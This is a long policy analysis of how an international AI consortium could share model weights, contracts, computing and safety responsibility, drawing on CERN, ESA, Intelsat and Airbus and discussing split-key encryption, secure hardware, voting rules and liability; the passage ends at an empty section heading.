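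Two other ESA rules could be useful. ESA's Council can decide to make particular technology freely available worldwide when that serves the agency's interests, according to ESA (2023). A consortium could likewise treat the open release of weights as an exception, decided model by model. ESA's members must share information, but they may withhold what they learned outside the agency if sharing it would harm their security, according to the convention text hosted by the Japanese space agency, JAXA. With that exception, the US could join a consortium without sharing research from its own intelligence agencies.

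Airbus's designs belong to the company, not its shareholders. Similarly, a government that held shares in an AI company would have no automatic right to a copy of the weights and would have to negotiate a licence like any other customer. In the original Airbus partnership, by contrast, each partner knew how to make its own parts. The British made the wings, for example, so the French and Germans could not easily build a complete airliner without them. An AI model does not divide naturally in this way, but encryption can create a similar division.

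### What members would get under the AI proposals

In MacAskill's proposal, the AGI project would hire one or more companies to develop the models but would own the models itself. Each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the model. MacAskill wants this safeguard and the shared kill switches in case the US takes over the data centres after creating AGI.

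Forethought's draft treaty requires the even split of computing between the US and the other founders, but it contains nothing about encryption or kill switches. It also gives members no right to a copy of the weights. Members would receive a share of the profits, influence over decisions and permission to buy advanced chips. They could also pay for access to approved models, as could other countries in good standing. MacAskill and Hadshar's 2025 paper had suggested giving a small group of founders full access to the technology.

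Belfield considers two ways for the US and its allies to share a model they have trained together. People in all the member countries could use it through one central service, which would make theft and misuse less likely. Or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and run a national service. Users would then get faster responses from a nearby data centre, and members would not have to send their citizens' data abroad.

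Belfield compares the licensed copies to low-enriched uranium, which a central plant could produce and ship to nuclear power stations under international inspection. Inspectors would watch the licensed bodies for illicit copying and for training that gave the model dangerous abilities. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much uranium arrives and check that none is missing, but copying a file leaves the original in place. Inspectors would have to monitor all the data leaving a site, and someone could still evade them by carrying out a storage drive.

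The risk of theft would also grow with the number of licensed sites. If each site had a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, nine sites with independent risks would have a 17% chance of at least one theft. RAND, a research institute, defines five security levels for model weights, and only the top two are meant to stop a determined state. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third level.

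Security has improved since then. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding its weights. Such limits work because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying out a one-terabyte file would take nearly four months. But a busy service would need a higher limit, and a government that controlled the building could remove the limit.

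Abecassis and colleagues would let the founders of their proposed partnership of middle powers decide whether to license the models, run a central service, release the weights openly or combine these options. The memo assumes licensing for illustration, and suggests that members could receive rights in proportion to the money, computing, data or staff they contribute. Proportional rights would be easier to apply to a central service than to licensed copies. A country that paid 5% of the cost could get 5% of the service's capacity, but its licensed copy would be as capable as any other member's.

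### How to split a key among nine governments

The simplest way to carry out MacAskill's idea would be to encrypt the weights with a secret number, called a key, and split the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three members should be able to recover it. A computer chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x. It gives each member one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two members can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the axis at 7. One member alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

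For nine founders and a threshold of six, the computer would use a curve that takes six points to determine:

y = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here k is the key and the other five coefficients are random. Each founder gets one point on the curve. Real systems use the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so five points reveal nothing about k.

The voting rules would give the US a veto over any decision to release the weights, but under this arrangement six of its eight partners could unlock them without it. Washington would probably object. The project could instead encrypt the weights twice, giving the US one key and splitting the other so that any five of the eight partners could recover it. Unlocking the weights would then require both the US and at least five partners.

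A split key can also fail. If four founders refused to cooperate or lost their parts, the other five could not recover the weights. The project might want a backup, but whoever held it could bypass the split key.

### Why the host would keep an advantage

Encryption protects weights in storage, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for computing with encrypted weights exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. Training is even harder to protect, because the weights change at every step and remain in the memory of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The country hosting the training run would have many chances to copy the weights before the founders encrypted the finished model.

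Protected hardware could reduce this risk. Some recent processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The founders could use them as follows:

1. The chip sends each founder a signed report on the software it is running. It signs with a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
2. The founders check that this is the software they approved and that it can't export the weights.
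3. Six founders send their parts of the decryption key in a form that only the sealed area can read.
4. The sealed area reconstructs the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

This works well against a hacker in another country, but less well against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, including keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports. With these keys they could also bypass the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. A government that guarded a data centre could do the same with much better equipment.

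The allies would also have to trust the chip manufacturers. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, and the US government might be able to make one of them approve a false report. Abecassis and colleagues want their partnership to use as little foreign computing as possible, partly because a foreign provider could tamper with its models. They accept that better hardware security might change this.

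Kill switches would give the allies some protection if the US took over the project's chips. They could stop a government from using the chips, but could not erase a copy of the model weights it had already moved elsewhere. They would also need to work while that government controlled the building. A chip that shut down unless it regularly received the founders' permission would be safer than one that shut down only when it received a signal, since the host government could block the signal.

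MacAskill's proposal does not specify whether one founder could use the kill switches alone. If so, a founder with 2% of the votes could shut down every model. Requiring several founders to act together would prevent this, but would also slow the response to a takeover.

The allies might get better protection by hosting half of the computing, as the draft treaty requires. If they ran the finished model in their own data centres, they would still have it after an American takeover. This would not prevent misuse, however, because each host could take a copy for itself.

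### If a member wants the model for its armed forces

Suppose Canada wants to train a consortium's model on classified sonar recordings to help its navy find submarines. Under CERN's rules, which bar work for military requirements, the consortium's staff could not help. But the Canadian navy could still use anything the consortium published. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) describes a stricter commitment at JINR, an international physics institute in Dubna, Russia, which declares that its results can be used only for peaceful purposes. A consortium with that rule would have to forbid the Canadian project.

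Intelsat's 1964 rules would also forbid this use, because members could use the shared technology only for the joint system. Under the 1971 terms, Canada could negotiate with the model's owner. ESA's convention limits the agency to peaceful purposes but lets members use agency-owned technology for their own purposes, so Canada could argue that its navy was entitled to the model. A company like Airbus could sell Canada a military version if export authorities agreed.

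Canada would also have to decide where to do the work. If it used the central service, it would be putting military secrets on machines that other governments guarded. It might accept this if the US ran a separate service for allied forces. The 1967 White House policy encouraged selected allies to use the American defence satellite system, normally at their own expense, instead of building their own. Using an American service would save Canada money, but its navy would depend on American permission.

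With its own copy, Canada could keep the recordings secret, but Belfield's inspectors would need to enter a military site to check how the navy was using the model. Under nuclear inspection rules, a country without nuclear weapons can arrange to take material out of normal inspection for a submarine reactor, though not for a bomb. An AI consortium could make a similar exception, but it would be difficult to confirm that a model adapted to find submarines was not also helping to plan cyberattacks. Forethought's 2025 paper suggests that AI might make such monitoring reliable enough, but does not explain how.

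A ban on military use might keep some countries from joining. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger armed forces among the benefits of their partnership. They also warn governments not to base defence planning on models whose owners can withdraw permission to use them, and note that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses. Members that joined to strengthen their armed forces would probably want a permanent right to adapt the weights.

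MacAskill's draft treaty does not ban military use, but it promises countries in good standing that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. These terms would probably allow Canada's submarine project. With a split key, Canada would still need five other founders to help unlock a copy of the weights for its navy. The US would also need five, but its half of the computing would give it a better chance of obtaining the weights without their approval. The allies would do best to agree on the terms for military use before the first large training run begins on American soil.

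## Who would get the contracts, jobs and data centres?

Governments that put public money into a joint project usually want some of it back as work for their own companies. ESA promises this in its treaty. Intelsat gave allied companies work only if they could compete for it, and each Airbus partner kept a part of the aircraft to build. An AI consortium would have less work to share, because much of its budget would go on chips that most members do not make.

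### How ESA measures a fair return

ESA's rule, geographic return, compares what a country pays with what its companies receive. The 1975 convention, published by the United Nations, defines a return coefficient for each country:

return coefficient = share of the value of all contracts awarded among member states ÷ share of all contributions

If a country pays 8% of the contributions and its companies win 6% of the contracts, its coefficient is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75. To raise that to the ideal of 1, its companies would need to win another 2% of the contracts, worth €200 million if ESA awarded €10 billion in total.

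ESA's Council sets a minimum coefficient, which under the convention cannot be lower than 0.8. *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* uses 0.98 as an example of a target. Members get back between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*.

The 1975 text requires a formal review every three years. If a country is below the minimum, the director general must propose ways to correct this within a year while following the normal contract rules. If the shortfall remains, the next proposals must give correcting it priority over those rules. ESA could then, for example, reserve a contract for that country's companies even if a foreign bidder had made a better offer.

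ESA gives contracts more weight if the work is technologically interesting, so it can't satisfy a country with routine jobs alone. An AI consortium with this rule would probably give more weight to research than to pouring concrete for a data centre.

ESA also calculates the return for each programme separately, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another. Bidders therefore form teams whose nationalities match the countries paying for the programme. ESA audits companies' nationality by checking where they have their registered office, make decisions, do research and carry out the contract. These tests would be hard to apply to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but an American parent company. Britain would want DeepMind's contracts to count as British work, but other members might object.

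### What the rule costs and what it brings in

In his EU report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi called geographic return a major obstacle to keeping up with changes in the launch market. According to European Spaceflight's summary, he argued that the rigid allocation of contracts made the industry less efficient, less innovative and slower to adapt. Much of the recent criticism followed delays to the Ariane 6 rocket, which first flew in 2024, about four years late. Technical problems and the pandemic also contributed to the delay, so it is limited evidence against geographic return.

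Supporters of ESA's geographical return rule say that governments would pay less without it. In November 2025 the German government told parliament that the rule gives every member a strong incentive to contribute, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Pläne der Bundesregierung für den Raumfahrtsektor* (2025). In *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, the industry association Eurospace credits the rule with creating the European space industry and says it is hard to imagine what could replace the public funding it secures. Eurospace has an interest in the rule because it represents companies that receive the contracts, but the German government helps pay for them.

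The best figures on the benefits come from Britain. A UK government evaluation put the cost of Britain's investments in ESA at £2.44 billion, based on its contributions from 2013 to 2022, and their economic impact at £7.0 billion, or about £2.87 per pound. The government also gives a figure of £7.49 per pound, which is hard to reconcile with those totals. Neither figure shows how much of the benefit came from geographic return, because British companies might have won much of the same work in open competition. The estimates also leave out any extra cost to the other members.

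### Matching payments to contracts

ESA has decided to keep geographic return but apply it more loosely. In December 2024 a working group from ESA, its member governments and industry recommended fewer separate return calculations and broader, more flexible programmes. ESA went further for the European Launcher Challenge, its optional programme for new commercial rockets, by introducing "fair contribution", under which companies choose their partners freely and governments then adjust their payments to match where the contracts went.

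Suppose two countries each pledge €100 million, and companies in the first country win €150 million of the work. Under strict geographic return, ESA would move €50 million of work to the second country. Under fair contribution, the first country would pay €150 million and the second €50 million.

This lets the lead company pick the best suppliers, but it makes the budget less certain. The first country may refuse to pay another €50 million, while the second still wants to cut its payment. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some industry officials doubted from the start that governments would accept what could amount to a subsidy.

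The governments' pledges in November 2025 suggest that national preferences remained strong. ESA had freed the companies to work across borders, but France and Spain still put all their Launcher Challenge money into domestic rockets.

In an AI consortium with votes based on payments, fair contribution would also change each country's share of the votes. A country would pay more and gain influence if its companies won more work. If they won less, it could save money but would have less say over the model.

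### Competition at Intelsat, specialisation at Airbus

Intelsat's 1964 agreement linked contracts to investment, but only for competitive bids. This favoured the Americans, who had a large technical lead. Forethought notes that COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the first satellite before the allies signed the agreement. The permanent treaty of 1971 dropped the link to investment and required Intelsat to choose the best combination of quality, price and delivery time.

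The allies could accept this because they mainly wanted a working telephone system. Members of an AI consortium might accept it too if they mainly wanted access to a good model. Those that hoped to build up their own AI companies would have more reason to ask for guaranteed work.

Airbus divided the work among its partners by letting each one specialise. British factories made the wings, German ones much of the fuselage, French ones the cockpit section and Spanish ones the tailplane. A factory that makes the same part for thousands of aircraft gets better at it, which is harder if every new project divides the work afresh. The drawback is that Airbus has to move large parts around Europe to final assembly lines in both Toulouse and Hamburg.

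Specialisation can also protect jobs better than shares do. Airbus still makes wings in Britain, long after BAE Systems sold its stake, because moving the work would be expensive. An AI consortium could have one country do safety testing and another prepare training data. These jobs would be easier to move than a wing factory, so a country would have less protection if it later gave up its shares.

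### How a joint fighter project broke down

France, Germany and Spain tried to share the work on a new fighter aircraft, the centrepiece of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) programme. The effort began in 2017 and ended on 8 June 2026, when Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron cancelled the joint aircraft, according to AFP's *Airbus-led group proposes alternative to Franco-German jet project* (2026).

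The main dispute was between the French company Dassault Aviation and Airbus, which represented Germany and Spain. Dassault was the lead company for the aircraft, but the three countries had planned to divide the work roughly into thirds, which gave Airbus about two-thirds. Dassault therefore could not freely choose its suppliers. When it sought more control, the German side objected.

The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and Merz said Germany needed neither capability. A better formula for dividing the work would not have settled that disagreement.

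By the next day, Airbus and seven other companies had sent the German government a proposal for a new fighter. Defence minister Boris Pistorius called it one of several options. Germany could also buy more American F-35s or join the fighter project of Britain, Japan and Italy, although joining late could cause technical problems. The head of the German air force favoured the F-35 as a stopgap. After nine years of work on a European aircraft, Germany might send more money to an American manufacturer.

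Dassault was in a strong position because it already built its own fighter, the Rafale, and could credibly work alone. A leading AI company in a consortium would be in a similar position. If it could train a frontier model without its partners, it would have little reason to give up control of the design so that another country's laboratory could have a third of the work. The members would need to choose one technical leader before dividing the contracts, and agree on what that leader could decide alone.

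The members would also have to agree on what the model is for. One government might want a model for its armed forces, while another might want a cheap assistant for schools and hospitals. Both could start from the same pre-trained model, which makes the problem easier than it was for the fighter. But the members would still have to decide which version got the scarce chips and engineers first.

### How much money would come back?

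Suppose a consortium without the United States spends €10 billion, 60% of it on chips from outside suppliers. That leaves €4 billion of work for the members. A country that contributes €1 billion, or 10% of the budget, would receive 10% of that work, or €0.4 billion, with a perfect coefficient of 1. The 60% is an assumption, and a project that rented computing or already owned chips would spend its money differently.

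ESA's formula would omit the other €0.6 billion, which would go on chips, because it counts only contracts awarded among the members. A country could therefore have a coefficient of 1 even though less than half of its money had come back. Staff salaries and administration would leave even less money for contracts.

If the US joined, American chips would count as work for a member. Suppose the US paid 52%, its share in Forethought's proposal for an AGI project, and American companies received the €6 billion for chips. The US would have a coefficient of at least 60 ÷ 52, or 1.15. If the other members received all of the remaining €4 billion of work, their combined coefficient would be only 40 ÷ 48, or 0.83. If American companies won more than €160 million of that work, the others' combined coefficient would fall below ESA's minimum of 0.8.

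The consortium could give off-the-shelf chips a low weight, as ESA can with routine work. That would improve the coefficients, but most of the money would still go to the US. Some of that money would flow back to countries in the chip supply chain. South Korean companies make memory for AI chips, for example, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the chips. Britain and Canada would gain much less this way, so they would have more reason to press for research jobs or data centres.

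### Why data centres are the main prize

The country that hosts the chips would gain a construction contract, new power lines, tax revenue and engineers who know how to run a large cluster. In the example, a single host would also have €6 billion of jointly owned hardware on its territory, even if it had paid only €1 billion. A finished data centre employs few people for its cost, so a government that mainly wanted jobs might do better with a research laboratory.

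The host would also have physical control, since its courts could freeze the equipment and its police could enter the building. Belfield points out that the Defense Production Act, the main law Washington might use to direct AI companies, can require companies to fill government orders before any others. If the consortium rented its machines from an American cloud company, the US government might be able to put its own orders ahead of the allies' without seizing the equipment.

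Electricity limits the choice of host. Belfield expects a frontier training run in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and says Canada, France and Scandinavia could help because they have cheap, plentiful energy. If the consortium chose sites only to share out contracts, every member might ask for a small data centre. Building them in a few countries with spare power could be faster, and the other members could take more of the research and software work.

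### Can several countries train one model?

Splitting a training run between countries used to look very inefficient because, in ordinary training, the sites process different text and must share their proposed changes to the model after every step. For a model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, one exchange is two terabytes, which would take 40 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. If the calculation for each step takes 20 seconds, the chips would be idle two-thirds of the time.

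In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo, a method that reduces this problem. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If they combine them every 100 steps, the same chips work for 2,000 seconds and then wait for 40, so they are idle about 2% of the time. In 2025, a Google team tested the method on models with up to 10 billion parameters. When well tuned, it matched or beat ordinary training, and it did relatively better as the models grew.

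Other groups have tried this over much longer distances. In late 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, across three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time computing when the sites were on different continents, and 96% when all the sites were in the US. In March 2026 Covenant AI described a 72-billion-parameter model that independent participants had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, over ordinary internet connections.

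Covenant's model is still far from the frontier. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took about a fortieth of the computing that Belfield gives for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Large companies provide better evidence that bigger training runs can work across sites. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 described training across several data centres, and in November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train models together. However, each company controlled all its sites and could pay for fast private connections between them.

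Training across the Atlantic therefore looks possible, though probably slower and more complicated than using one site. Belfield argued in 2024 that splitting the computing would be less efficient and more expensive, and would make it harder to secure and monitor the work and to reassure rivals that no secret training was under way. Belfield did not measure these effects, and the results since then weaken the efficiency argument.

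DiLoCo does much less to address the argument about security, because every site holds a complete copy of the model throughout training, and a thief or a disloyal host needs to reach only one. Each site could instead hold different layers of the model, so that no country had all the weights. But data would then have to cross between countries at every training step, and a failure at one site could stop the whole run.

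A consortium could also divide the work by stage, doing pre-training at one site and using other countries' data centres for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Prime Intellect showed in 2025 that scattered machines could generate these attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Each machine needed updated weights only occasionally and sent back mostly text. Running the finished model for users is even easier to distribute. Every site would still need a copy of the weights, so the consortium might use only a few well-guarded sites.

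### Half in the United States, or all of it

MacAskill would split the computing evenly between the US and the other eight founders. The large American share is meant to attract Washington. He also notes that the US generally has cheaper electricity than the other likely founders and can expand its supply more easily. The allies' half is still generous, since they would own only 15% of the project.

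However, the draft treaty allows the allied half to be in one country. Canada would be a natural choice, since it is the only one of those eight founders on Belfield's list of places with abundant energy. Britain or Japan might then own part of the project without hosting any of it. Later members could buy equity, but the treaty would not let them host any of the computing.

Belfield proposes keeping every cluster in the US, arguing that it has the power supply, companies and security to run them. This would make the clusters simpler to guard, but the allies would have to rely on Washington's promises for access to hardware they had helped to buy. They would also lose most of the contracts for building and running the data centres.

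In the €10 billion consortium described earlier, the US pays €5.2 billion, and €4 billion is left after buying chips. If half of that €4 billion goes on buildings, power and operations, the other members could receive at most €2 billion of work for their €4.8 billion under Belfield's rule, and up to €3 billion under MacAskill's. Neither amount would meet ESA's minimum return ratio of 0.8 if chip purchases counted in full.

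Arguments over work-share would continue even if everything were put in the US. Belfield expects politics to influence which part of the country gets the cluster, so members of Congress might bargain for the site much as ESA's member governments bargain for contracts.

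## Who would be responsible for safety?

Someone in an AI consortium has to set the standard a model must meet, test the model against it, stop a training run or release if the model fails, and pay for any harm. One body could hold all four duties, but it would then be judging its own work. Three of the templates divide them like this:

| Duty | CERN | ESA | Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | CERN | ESA | EU lawmakers and the aviation regulator |
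| Testing | Project teams, checked by CERN's safety unit | Project teams, checked by ESA's Independent Safety Office | Airbus, checked by the regulator |
| Stopping unsafe work | Director-general | Director-general | The regulator |
| Paying for harm | CERN | ESA, then its member states for damage from space objects | Airbus |

Intelsat offers little guidance on safety. Its committee set technical standards for ground stations and voted on launches, but a failed satellite mainly cost its owners money, and nobody had to decide whether a working one was too dangerous to switch on.

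### Safety at CERN, ESA and Airbus

CERN writes its own safety rules, taking Swiss, French and EU law into account. Under its *Safety Policy*, the host country's law applies only where CERN has no rule of its own. The director-general is ultimately responsible for safety, so the person who has to get the accelerator running also decides whether it is safe to run. A safety unit reports directly to the director-general and, according to CERN's *Safety at work*, clears experiments with major safety implications on the director-general's behalf.

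CERN had outside scientists help assess the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. Before the collider started in 2008, some people feared that its collisions could create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. Scientists from CERN, an American university and a Russian institute wrote a risk study. The president of CERN's Council then asked for an independent opinion from the Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 outside scientists. Five of them examined the study in detail, and the full committee endorsed it unanimously, according to CERN.

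The study's main argument was that cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions on Earth without harm. Those collisions had at least as much energy as the collider's, and there had been about 100,000 times as many as the collider would produce in its lifetime. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* also relied on the survival of white dwarfs, very dense stars that dangerous black holes would have destroyed. It warned that the white dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders.

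An AI consortium could copy CERN's outside review, but its reviewers would have no natural evidence comparable to the cosmic-ray collisions that CERN's reviewers relied on. A finding that one model is safe would be weak evidence that a more capable one is, so the reviewers would have to start again with each generation, probably with only weeks between the end of training and the planned release.

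ESA sets some of its safety limits as numbers. Under a 2014 instruction quoted in training material from ESA, the risk that a returning spacecraft injures or kills someone must not exceed 1 in 10,000. If an uncontrolled return would exceed that limit, ESA has to steer the spacecraft down to a safer place. A project that can't meet the current debris policy, set out by ESA (2023), needs a waiver:

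1. The director in charge of the project applies to the head of the Independent Safety Office.
2. The head of that office convenes a panel of independent experts to analyse the request.
3. An assessment board, which the same person chairs, makes a recommendation.
4. ESA's director-general decides.

This procedure would suit an AI laboratory in some ways. The agency sets the limit before anyone knows which project will break it, and a director-general who wants an exception has to hear from the experts first. But the Independent Safety Office belongs to ESA's own engineering directorate, so it is independent of the projects but not of the agency. The limit would also be harder to copy than the procedure. Engineers can estimate the risk from falling debris using the spacecraft's mass, its path and the population below. Nobody can estimate with similar confidence the chance that a model will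 help someone start an epidemic, so AI developers usually set limits on what a model can do instead.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets the requirements for each new Airbus design and decides whether to certify it, so Airbus can't approve its own aircraft. EASA's *Section I* (2018), the part of EU aviation law that lists the agency's tasks, lets EASA investigators demand documents and enter premises, subject to national law. At EASA's request, the European Commission can fine a company up to 4% of its annual turnover.

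EASA can also act quickly after an aircraft enters service. In late 2025 an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots, and Airbus identified a flight-control computer as a possible cause. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the original emergency order, Airbus told airlines on 28 November to replace the computer, and EASA made this compulsory the same day. From 29 November, an affected aircraft could not carry passengers until its airline had fixed it. The order covered about 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). On newer ones, engineers mostly had to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most.

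A consortium that ran its model through a central service could go back to an earlier version just as fast, but it could not roll back copies of the weights it had already given out.

### What the AI proposals assign

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) gave safety the largest role. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its task would be to build it as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. Governments would ban everyone else from training runs of more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones. It would slowly build more capable models if it could prove these safe, and otherwise stop and wait for new evidence.

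This rule makes stopping the default, so nobody has to win a vote to halt the work. But the proposal has no voting rules and does not say who would judge the proof. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe, so a strict judge would stop MAGIC at its first step.

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought defines a safe model as one that has passed extensive tests to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and that can't help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. The draft does not specify who would run the tests, so the companies hired to develop the AI might test their own work. Decisions on the AI's goals, its release and the project's scaling policy would each need two-thirds of the votes.

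Stopping a training run is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so a simple majority would settle it. With 52% of the votes, the US could continue a run that every ally wanted to stop. The scaling policy could prevent this by requiring the developer to stop whenever a test result crossed a set limit. The members would then need to name someone other than the US to decide whether a result had crossed the limit.

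Belfield would rely more on outsiders. Before a large training run, the developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power stations already do. The developer might later also need regulators' approval to start the run and to release the model, and independent testers could examine the model during and after training. A new International AI Agency would set common standards and could oversee the US-led partnership.

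The agency's strongest sanction would be to cut off a country's supply of advanced chips. That would be hard to use against the US, whose companies design most of them. Belfield also describes chips that would start a training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. This would let each ally veto starting a run, but not releasing the finished model.

In the European laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose, the managers and a board of outside experts would write a safety framework together, and the member governments would approve it. For example, a model that passed a certain level of skill in synthetic biology might need closer monitoring and better protection against theft. The same board would help enforce the framework and audit the laboratory's compliance with it, so it would partly be auditing its own work. The plan also includes a second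 expert board that would carry out internal audits, and the governments could have that board audit compliance with the safety framework too.

### Two allies object to a release

Suppose the six-member consortium from the earlier example has finished a model, and tests show that it can plan an attack on a power grid. The US, with 60 of the 100 votes, wants to release the model with extra filters. Britain and Japan, with ten votes each, object. Germany (ten votes), Canada and the Netherlands (five each) side with the US.

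Four of the six members, with 80 votes between them, are in favour, which is enough to approve the release under every rule except unanimity. The table shows how many allies it would take to stop the release. The last column assumes that withdrawing a model needs the same vote as releasing it.

| Rule | Do Britain and Japan stop the release? | Fewest allies who could stop it | Fewest allies who could withdraw the model later if the US disagreed |
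|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of weighted votes | No | Impossible | Impossible |
| Two-thirds of weighted votes | No | Four | Impossible |
| Intelsat's largest member plus 12.5 | No | Three | Impossible |
| Two-thirds of weighted votes and four of six members | No | Three | Impossible |
| One vote each, four of six | No | Three | Four |
| Unanimity | Yes | One | Impossible |

If two founders with average shares objected in MacAskill's nine-member project, the other seven would hold about 63% of the equity. If all equity counted, the US would need another 3.4 percentage points from later members to reach the two-thirds needed to release the model under the draft treaty. If only the founders' shares counted, the US could release it alone.

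In Belfield's partnership, the US would listen to Britain and Japan and then decide. The two allies could ban the model at home, but a ban would not protect their power grids from someone using the model in another country.

The other templates' safety rules would give Britain and Japan no formal role at first. Under CERN's rules, they would have to persuade the Council if the director-general cleared the model. Under ESA's, the project would need a waiver if the model broke a limit, and the director-general might have to overrule the experts to grant it. A regulator like EASA could refuse to certify the model regardless of how the members voted. Such a regulator would protect the two allies best in this case, if it had legal authority over the consortium and the US could not replace its leaders.

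### Why release and halt need separate rules

A high voting threshold encourages caution before a release but makes it harder to reverse a release that proves unsafe. This is clearest under unanimity, where any ally can block a release but even all the allies together cannot reverse one without US agreement.

The members could keep a high threshold for releasing a model but make it much easier to pause one. For example, any two members, or the head of an independent safety office, might be able to suspend a model for 30 days. After that, the model would return only if the members approved it again under the release rule. Britain and Japan could use the 30 days to run more tests and try to persuade one more ally. If they failed, the US and its three supporters could bring the model back.

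Pausing a training run would cost more. If a cluster costs $20.6 billion, as Abecassis and colleagues expect for 2028, and its chips last four years, leaving them idle for 30 days would waste about $420 million. The loss would be smaller if the chips did other work during the pause. A member with a competing company at home might also call for pauses only to delay the project, so the treaty would need to limit how often each member could call for one.

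Rules can also make it too hard to release a model. Suppose each of the six members has one vote and judges the model independently. Each has a 10% chance of objecting to a safe model and a 70% chance of objecting to a dangerous one.

| Objections needed to block a release | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | 0.1% |
| Two | 11% | 1% |
| Three | 1.6% | 7% |

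These percentages are invented, and real members would not judge independently if they all read the same test report. If the testers missed the dangerous capability, all six members might approve the model, whatever the voting rule. Separate tests by several countries would help. Belfield suggests that national AI safety institutes could save effort by specialising, with one concentrating on biological risks, for example, but then only one institute would be looking for each kind of danger.

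The rules could also treat releasing weights differently from opening a service, because the consortium can close a service again but can't recall released weights. MacAskill's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for both, although releasing weights seems to call for a higher threshold.

### Who would pay for harm?

People harmed by a consortium's model would normally seek compensation from the consortium. They might not get any if it was immune from lawsuits or had run out of money. Its main assets would be chips that lose value quickly and a model that few people might want after an accident. Compensation would then depend on whether the member governments had to pay.

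Space law assigns responsibility most clearly. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. ESA has accepted these duties for its own launches, so an injured state would first claim from ESA. If ESA did not pay the agreed or awarded sum within six months, the injured state could claim from the ESA members that had joined the convention, each of which would be liable for the full amount.

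Suppose an AI treaty copied this rule and a model did €10 billion of damage in India. If the six-member consortium failed to pay, India could demand all €10 billion from the Netherlands, which had paid only 5% of the project's costs. The Netherlands could try to recover €9.5 billion from its partners, but if the US refused to pay its €6 billion, the Dutch might be left with most of the bill, even if they had voted against releasing the model. A small ally that accepted such a rule would have good reason to ask for a veto over releases, or for a written promise from the US to cover its share.

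Some parts of the convention would not suit AI. It covers death, injury and damage to property, so a bank that lost money in a cyberattack might get nothing. It also excludes a launching state's own nationals, so citizens of the member countries would need another way to claim. Investigators can identify a satellite from its debris, but they may struggle to show which model an attacker used. The convention has also rarely been tested. In the best-known case, a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

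Without such a treaty, the members might owe nothing. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments, bought tin with borrowed money to support its price. It ran out of funds in October 1985 with debts of about £900 million. Its creditors sued the member governments, but in 1989 Britain's highest court ruled that the council was a separate legal person and its members were not responsible for its debts. The governments later settled for £182.5 million, about a fifth of what was owed.

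In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission completed a set of articles on the responsibility of international organisations. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments can use them as a guide. Under the articles, a state is not responsible for an organisation's unlawful act just because it is a member. It can be responsible if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party, led that party to rely on its responsibility, or used the organisation to get around one of its own obligations. The articles deal only with breaches of international law, so they might not cover a disaster caused by a model that a consortium released after careful tests.

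A company would protect governments in a similar way, since shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Under either legal form, the founders could require the consortium to build up a compensation fund or buy insurance before each release. An insurer would also have its own reasons to check the tests.

### Would a consortium make AI safer at all?

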